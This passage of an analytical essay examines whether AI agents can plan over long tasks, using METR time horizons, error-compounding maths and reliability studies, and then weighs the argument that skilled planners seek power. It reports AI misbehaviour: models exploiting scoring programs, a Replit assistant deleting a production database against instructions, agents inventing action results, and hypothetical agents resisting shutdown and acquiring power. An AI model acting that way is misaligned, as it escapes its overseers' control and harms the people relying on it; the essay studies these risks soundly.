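A model doesn't need to keep a plan in its activations if it can write the plan down. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has been the most prominent sceptic about whether language models can plan even when they write plans down. Maar and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Kambhampati and his co-authors that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it spends the same amount of time on every token however hard the problem is. This is a good argument against unlimited planning within a single token, but it has less force against a model that writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, because each token adds another round of computation and the text preserves the intermediate results.

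Kambhampati's group also produced PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles. Many come from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Solutions to such puzzles are common in textbooks and online, so a model might succeed by adapting one it has seen. PlanBench therefore includes a version that replaces the names with unrelated words. If "stack" becomes "feast", the instruction to stack one block on another sounds like nonsense, but the rules keep the same structure and every solution still works once translated. A conventional planning program, which searches through possible sequences of actions, treats the names as arbitrary labels and does equally well on both versions. Language models of the GPT-4 generation did much worse on the renamed version.

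The lower scores suggest that the models relied heavily on recall, but they don't prove that the models can't plan at all. People would also find chess harder if someone renamed the pieces and described the rules in nonsense words, because they would have to keep checking what everything meant.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers published in June 2025, reported that reasoning models failed completely once certain puzzles became complex enough. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a pile of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Critics replied that the test partly measured how long an answer a model could write. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. A simple rule generates all of them. If a model knows the rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the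 time, it will complete the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and the fifteen-disc puzzle practically never. A model can therefore fail a long puzzle because it made a mistake while carrying out a correct plan.

### Unfamiliar environments and the harness

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. It places a system in interactive environments that are new to it, so it has to find out what its actions do. Humans can solve all of the environments. The best AI score at release was 0.50%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra that day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and the model scored 99.9%.

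Recall is a poor explanation for scores this high in unfamiliar environments, although developers had known the test's format for six months. It is harder to say how much of the result is due to the model, because the same model's scores on the two harnesses differed by 37 percentage points. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks and found repeatedly that a better harness lets the same model complete longer tasks. They list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

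The answer depends partly on what the harness does. If it only stores notes and returns them when needed, the model still chooses the actions, much as a person with a notebook does. If it generates many possible sequences of actions and has the model rate them, the harness does much of the planning. In the complete Leela engine, which works somewhat like this, people wrote the search and training produced the network. Carlsmith's definition covers the combined system in both cases, so the threshold claim depends less on which part plans than on whether the whole system does. The division matters more for predicting what a model will do in a new harness, since its score in the old one may be far too low.

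### Travel plans

Results on ordinary errands look much worse. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a simulated world built from real map data for six cities. All nine used the same harness, with tools for searching places, checking routes and reading local news. The most demanding tasks were multi-day itineraries. One traveller wanted three days in London, with a visit to a museum a short drive from the hotel before checking in at 14:00, lunch for at most £10 the next day, and a train to catch on the third afternoon.

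| Task | Average success | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a place that meets several conditions | 24.1% | 38.0% |
| Decide whether a journey is possible | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| Arrange a meeting for several people | 30.8% | 43.8% |
| Choose a place that is safe at the time | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| Plan an itinerary over several days | 3.4% | 8.7% |

GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the nine models, so the contrast with ARC-AGI-3 comes partly from comparing different models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 was given both tests and scored about 30% in the unfamiliar environments but 1.3% on the itineraries.

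One likely reason is that an itinerary has many requirements, and failing a single one can ruin it. If a trip has 15 independent requirements and an agent meets each one 85% of the time, it will meet all 15 on only about 9% of trips. The agent also gets little warning when it makes a mistake. In an interactive puzzle, a bad move usually has a visible effect, and the agent can try something else. If an agent invents a museum's opening hours, the simulation doesn't correct it, and the rest of the itinerary may look sensible.

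Zhou and colleagues' analysis of the failures supports this. They attributed 82.5% of failures in an unchanging world to problems with finding, checking or combining evidence. In the largest group, 37.3%, the agent made claims it had no evidence for. A language model classified the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but errors of spatial reasoning were far less common. As with the sales agent that misjudged its chance of winning a contract, looking ahead helps little when the facts are wrong, so a system that plans can still score low on such a task.

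The harness may also explain some of the gap. Zhou and colleagues used the same general design for every model, which makes the comparison fair but may keep each model from performing at its best. They also tested the models before publishing the benchmark, so developers had no chance to prepare for it.

Missing facts don't explain every failure. In a second experiment, the simulated world changed while the agents were working. A restaurant might close, for example, or traffic might make a journey too slow. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, mostly because agents did nearly all their checking early. Zhou and colleagues then gave three of the models every relevant update directly. Those models had succeeded 21.9% of the time in the unchanging world and 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves. With the updates supplied, they reached 16.3%, recovering more than half of the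 loss. Across all nine models, even when an agent had seen every relevant change, it made the right final decision only 43% of the time. In another 36% of those runs, it reported the changes correctly but still chose wrongly, which looks like a failure to revise the plan.

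## Joining separate abilities in one long task

Some of the agents in the changing city reported every relevant change correctly but still made the wrong decision. They had the separate abilities the task required but failed to connect them.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online bookshop to a new payment provider. The agent can read documentation, write code, run tests and write emails well, but it still has to split the job into parts and put them in a workable order. Refunds, for instance, must work before the switch, because customers will ask for them the same day. The agent also has to choose a suitable ability for each part. To learn how the new provider rounds prices, it could guess, read the documentation or send a test payment. It then has to remember what it learns. If the old provider takes prices in euros and the new one takes them in cents, an agent that forgets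 this will sell a €19 book for 19 cents. Finally, it has to check its work and, when a test payment fails, find the earlier step that caused the failure and undo it without breaking the rest.

Besides forgetting earlier decisions, agents may declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal, as Chen and colleagues note. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it unless something outside the model shows whether it was right. In the bookshop, a test payment would show whether the code was right, but rereading the code might not.

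### How small errors add up

As with the Tower of Hanoi and the itineraries, an agent that completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to give the number of steps at which the agent's success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
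|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Each doubling of task length requires the agent to halve its error rate, which barely raises the score when the rate is already low. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow while task length keeps doubling.

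An agent can also become more likely to finish a long task by correcting more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it errs on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This seems to be part of why models can now complete longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, attributes much of the growth in task length to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

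The steps of a real task aren't equally hard, and the weakest ability can decide the outcome. Suppose a task uses five skills once each, and the agent succeeds 99% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the fifth. It will complete the task in 0.99⁴ × 0.20 ≈ 19% of attempts. Making the four good skills perfect would only raise this to 20%, but improving the fifth to 90% would raise it to 86%. Someone who watched only the complete task would see the agent go from usually failing to usually succeeding, though only one of its five skills had changed.

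This *last-missing-ability effect* partly supports the threshold claim, because it explains how a modest change in one ability can make many existing abilities useful. But it doesn't guarantee a sudden change. The success rate for the whole task rises in proportion to the success rate of the fifth skill, so if that skill improves slowly, overall performance does too. The change is sharper when a task uses the weak skill repeatedly. If the agent needs it ten times and everything else goes perfectly, the chance of success is 0.1% when the skill works half the time, 35% when it works 90% of the time, and 90% when it works 99% of the time.

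An agent's abilities can differ widely in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% that involve launching them, and 25% that involve writing the code that runs finished models. But a planner can sometimes avoid relying on its weakest skill. An agent that adds badly can write a program to do the sum, and one that can't judge a design can ask a person. A missing ability stops a planner completely only if every available route depends on it.

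### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of a task by the working time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts at each task to get the task's length. It then gives a model a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance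 is 50%. The horizon describes task difficulty and has little to do with how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's typical long task resembles repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence that a model can combine its abilities. The evidence is imperfect because long tasks may also contain harder individual steps.

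| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

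The first four values come from an update in which METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. On the original suite, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. On the larger suite, it had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks accounts for part of the difference. On the larger suite, METR's estimate for GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

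METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of the tasks it has. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this suite as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview's time horizon is given only as "at least 16 hours" and could be far higher.

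The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

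But a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily each time the length is multiplied by the same factor. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth since GPT-4 came from crossing the range below 30 minutes.

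METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This weakness matters particularly in long tasks, because an agent that can't tell whether its work is good won't know when to fix it.

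### Benchmark tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are so unrealistic that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. A program can score all of the tasks, none involves other agents, and few have severe consequences for mistakes or require the agent to use a scarce resource efficiently. METR acknowledges these limitations, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people, instead of a program, judge the whole result. It also says that its human completion times better represent a new employee or freelancer than someone who already knows the project.

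According to OpenAI's figures for its own research, in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts such figures with METR's and concludes that benchmarks dramatically overestimate what AI can do by itself. He also argues that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than METR's trend suggests.

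He is right about the level. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a rival model. The evidence on growth is more mixed. In March, OpenAI's estimated success rates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's estimates gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which would mean a doubling about every five months. This calculation is rough, relies on OpenAI's own estimates, and extends the curve below the two-hour tasks in the data. Still, it suggests that the 50% horizon for real work may be following a similar trend from a much lower starting point.

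The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead measures how far agents get in one long task, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, 3 successes in 10 would mean a 96.3% success rate per step, and 6 in 10 would mean 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts each, chance could also explain much of the difference. Opus 4.6's average is harder to interpret because small errors might have stopped it at many different points, or a single step might have blocked most attempts. In the second case, a model that improved at only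 that step might complete far more of the attack.

### Whether errors are independent

The calculations so far assume that every step carries the same risk, whatever has happened before. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind for METR's results, suggesting that an agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

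Under Ord's half-life model, an agent's 50% time horizon should always be about 3.1 times its 80% time horizon, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) is about 3.1. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. The table compares the half-life model, set to match the 50% horizon, with a METR-style curve that passes through both horizons.

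| Length of task | Success rate with a constant risk | Success rate on METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The half-life model overestimates success on short tasks and probably underestimates it on long ones. The 33% figure for 16-hour tasks depends partly on the shape of METR's curve, because METR's suite had few tasks that long.

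One reason for the mismatch is that tasks that take people equally long can differ in how well they suit a model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% success rate therefore often doesn't have an even chance of success on each task.

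When an agent is more reliable at some tasks than others, long tasks are more feasible than its average error rate suggests. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of its tasks and at 98% of steps in the other half. Its average is 98.95%, which would imply a 4% chance of completing 300 steps. But it would complete about 37% of 300-step tasks, because it would complete 74% of those it is good at and almost none of the others. Multiplying an average success rate therefore doesn't reliably show that an agent can't complete a long task.

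Errors can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required little planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts.

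The team then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, even though its length and format stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Since training rewards a model for continuing text in the most likely way, a record full of mistakes may make another mistake a likely continuation. Larger models coped better with a long record when its answers were correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

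Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and found that deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason. Neither remedy is easy to apply to an agent in a long project. The bookshop agent has to rely on its own earlier decisions, and some of them may be based on the mistaken belief that the new provider counts in euros.

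Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. Without it, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning added up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Real tasks involve more kinds of error than addition does, but they also offer more chances to correct mistakes, which this experiment did not count.

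### Whether long tasks test anything new

A long task may be harder than several short ones only because it offers more chances to fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate this from other kinds of difficulty. For example, a programming agent might have to make four repairs. Researchers first test it on each repair separately, starting each time from a version of the program in which the earlier repairs are correct. If it succeeds 80% of the time at each, its predicted success rate for the whole job is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They then run the same agent on the whole job from the beginning, in the same harness.

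If the agent succeeds in about 41% of attempts, length has added nothing except more chances to fail. If it succeeds in 10%, something about the long run has made the work harder. Peng and colleagues measure the difference by the *horizon residual*,

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

where P_expected is the prediction and P_observed the actual success rate. For 41% and 10% the residual is 1.41, and when the prediction is correct it is 0. It can also be negative, for example if an agent that goes through the whole job learns something early on that helps it later. The residual doesn't identify a cause. To find one, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, such as clearing the record between repairs or correcting the agent's earlier code.

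Peng and colleagues found no study that had made the full comparison, but some had made parts of it. The clearest evidence comes from ChainSWE, a set of 304 programming problems arranged in 100 chains. Agents solved 58.9% of the problems when they started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In one setting, almost half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on problems that the same systems had solved when they started from correct code.

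SWE-Milestone shows a larger drop that is harder to interpret. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each stage of a software project from a clean starting point, but the best score was 38% when they worked through a project continuously. Ordinary compounding could explain much of this, because four dependent stages at 80% each would give 41%. Compounding is a less plausible explanation for one agent's results on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where the score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. It would produce a drop that large only if about 22 stages depended on one another, and the benchmark has 98 stages across seven projects, an average of 14 per project.

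In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very large software tasks, the harness condensed the record partway through 71 runs, and none of them succeeded. Runs without condensing succeeded 8.9% of the time, a rate that would have produced about six successes in 71 runs. The summaries may have omitted something important, or the harness may have condensed mostly runs that had become long because they were already going badly. These explanations are hard to separate. Peng and colleagues recommend comparing agents that do the same work with a full record, a condensed record and no record.

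Long tasks seem to test something that matched short ones miss, at least in software, and the effect of inherited mistakes is the best-supported part of that difference. This fits the experiments on self-conditioning, although in ChainSWE the mistakes were in the code as well as the record. Testing abilities separately can therefore overestimate how well an agent will combine them, or underestimate an agent that is good at noticing and repairing its own mistakes.

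### Doing the same thing twice

Whether repeated attempts help depends on how an agent fails. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, and the result can be checked reliably, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. If the agent always fails at that task, more attempts are useless. Both kinds of failure can produce the same average success rate across tasks.

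Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore ran every task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, which consists of research tasks that require web browsing and files, and τ-bench, in which agents deal with airline customers. For each task they calculated a consistency score,

(2p − 1)²

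where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to use similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of approaching a problem. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the agents with broken tools and reworded instructions. Most handled the broken tools well, but some models could still fail after a harmless change of wording.

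An agent that knows which steps are likely to be wrong can check them or ask for help. Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. When they stated 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA, they hadn't become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent needs that ability to repair nine errors in ten, because it can't identify the errors from an estimate of its overall error rate, even an accurate one.

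Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one score and found that it had improved only slightly in 24 months, though accuracy had risen a great deal. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. The overall score depends on how they weighted its parts, and they used only one harness for each benchmark, so a better harness might give different results. METR's longer time horizons are consistent with these findings, because a 50% horizon can grow when a model becomes able to do more kinds of long task, even if it remains erratic at many of them.

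Rabanser and colleagues kept harmful mistakes out of the combined score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look excellent on average. Recent models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violations. The paper also cites a Replit programming assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Calculations that assume mistakes can be repaired apply only to those that the agent or someone else can undo. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable in a job where its actions take effect immediately.

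## From skilled planning to seeking power

The adversarial version of the threshold claim predicts that some skilled planners will gain or keep power that their designers never meant them to have. The argument for this prediction has four premises:

1. Systems that are good at long tasks pursue objectives persistently.
2. Power helps with most objectives.
3. A planner with strategic awareness will recognise that power would help with its own objective.
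4. Some of these planners will act on this against their designers' wishes.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, computing resources and influence over people. Any of the premises could be false while the others are true. A persistent system might not understand its own situation, and a system that understands it perfectly might have an objective that power wouldn't help it achieve.

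### What a strategically aware system understands

Carlsmith suggests two questions for judging whether a planner has *strategic awareness*: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system plans with a world model that would let it answer such questions about as well as a person could.

AlphaGo fails this test because its world model covers only the Go board. Someone could switch the computer off mid-game, but that isn't a move in Go, so AlphaGo can't represent it or plan to prevent it, however well it plays.

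Language models are harder to judge because they can discuss their own shutdown at length, but Carlsmith counts a system as strategically aware only if it uses such knowledge in choosing what to do. A good essay by the bakery agent about what would happen if the bank closed its account would show only that the agent has the knowledge. If the agent learns that the account will close on Friday and pays the flour supplier on Thursday, it has probably used what it knows. Strategic awareness also comes in degrees, and an agent might understand one bank account well without understanding much about its own position in the world.

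### Whether long tasks require wanting something

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He defines "wanting" by behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering toward it whatever obstacles it meets, whether or not it feels anything.

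His reason is that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a long plan in full. Suppose a research project consists of 20 experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. The practical alternative is to do one experiment, look at the result and decide what to do next. But this works only if the researcher keeps the same aim throughout. A system that took up a new aim after every surprise would rarely finish anything difficult.

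Soares adds that the system's aim need not be the one its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good food and the admiration of their friends. Pursuing these things usually led to descendants, until people invented contraception and kept pursuing them while having fewer children. An AI system might likewise pursue a goal that only happened to go along with success in training. If people then tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle for it to get around.

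In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that this argument confuses two senses of "want". In the first sense, a language model wants X if, when asked how to achieve X, it suggests ways to do so and to get around any obstacles. People can change what it wants by changing the prompt. In his view, the danger comes from wants that people can't control or test. He therefore thought it "a sleight of hand" to show that long tasks require the first kind of wanting and conclude that AI systems will undermine safety measures.

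Another commenter described a way to train an agent for a six-month project without giving it a six-month objective. A person would rate how promising an hour of the agent's work seemed for the project. The agent might then learn to do whatever the rater would approve of, without having the project's outcome as a goal. Companies similarly achieve long-term goals that many of their employees don't care about. The commenter admitted that this method might produce less capable agents. He also said his reassurance applied to agents whose abilities came mostly from imitating people and from human engineering, and would no longer hold if most of their power came from reinforcement learning.

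That is a big concession, because developers have since moved toward training agents by reinforcement on whole runs. People can still redirect today's agents with a new prompt, so this shift doesn't show that Soares was right. But one of the main reasons for expecting agents to stay redirectable is weaker than it was in 2023. Christiano thought that a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it. He doubted that long tasks had much to do with this.

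### Measuring how hard a model tries

Some evidence connects long tasks with the kind of persistence Soares describes. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks. In preliminary results, agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. But more capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability caused the higher SWE-bench scores.

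A model might also be able to do something and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, one task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and that a model could average 17 cm, given how well it measures, if it made full use of that skill. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allow.

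Everitt and colleagues first tested each model's abilities separately. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of a block. Each measurement was slightly wrong, but the model could take any number of measurements and average them. The team used the model's errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

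Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed and came close to using their abilities fully. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

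A model's skills were a poor guide to how fully it used them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was its only task. But it did no better than the other models in a longer task, where it also had to choose the arrangement, some of its actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. This doesn't refute Soares, who is talking about success at long tasks rather than skill at their parts. A model needs both the skill and the persistence to succeed at the longer task, which is roughly his point.

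Models that were more goal-directed in one task tended to be so in the others, and most of them were more willing to rebuild a tower that had fallen down. Persistence therefore seems to be partly a property of the model. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard models pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers may have also trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, in which case a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that objective well. The results are from spring 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions.

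### Whether failures have a direction

If a capable system had a settled objective of its own, we would expect it to depart from our wishes in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this way or more or less at random. They divided a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose two bakery agents should each order 20 sacks of flour, and we run each four times.

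| Agent | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 24, 24, 25 | 16 | 0.5 | 3% |
| B | 16, 18, 22, 24 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Agent A acts as if it wanted 24 sacks. Agent B makes mistakes in both directions, and they don't seem to serve any purpose.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This might have happened only because hard questions take longer, so the team also divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

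The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the result may be due more to the questions than to the models. The pattern would still be real, but would be a weaker basis for predicting how future systems will fail.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

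Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures only the proportion of a model's errors that is random. A model that hardly ever makes a mistake, but whose few mistakes are random, has very high error-incoherence and could still be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The team had measured whether a model's errors agree from one attempt to the next, not whether its errors within a single attempt fit together.

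The argument about power depends mainly on what an agent does within a single run. An agent might try to get more money in one run, more computing power in the next and access to someone's email in a third. Its errors would look incoherent across runs, even though it might have pursued each aim with great persistence. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the incoherence measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

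Extending the result to more capable systems raises another problem. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously mistaken objective. They point out that when the training objective is wrong, greater skill reduces variance but leaves the error from that objective in place. Suppose this error contributes 4 to the squared error of the sales agent rewarded for signatures. If variance falls from 12 to 1 as the agent improves, error-incoherence falls from 75% to 20%. The agent makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain come from pursuing the wrong objective.

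The evidence supports a modest form of the first premise. An agent can't finish a long, unpredictable task unless it keeps returning to the same aim, and models differ in how reliably they do this. It's much less clear that models also acquire objectives that a new prompt can't change.

### Why more options usually help

Bostrom's list of widely useful aims includes keeping one's objectives unchanged, improving one's own thinking and developing technology, as well as acquiring resources and continuing to operate. Turner and colleagues tried to give part of this instrumental convergence thesis a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by treating power as the ability to reach many different outcomes.

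An example shows how their theorem works. A robot comes to a fork where the left path leads only to end state A, and the right path leads to a junction where it can choose between end states B, C and D. The robot stays in whichever end state it reaches, and each has a value to the robot.

There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four end states. A gets the highest value in 6 of these, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. If we draw the values independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, all 24 are equally likely, so going right is best three times in four.

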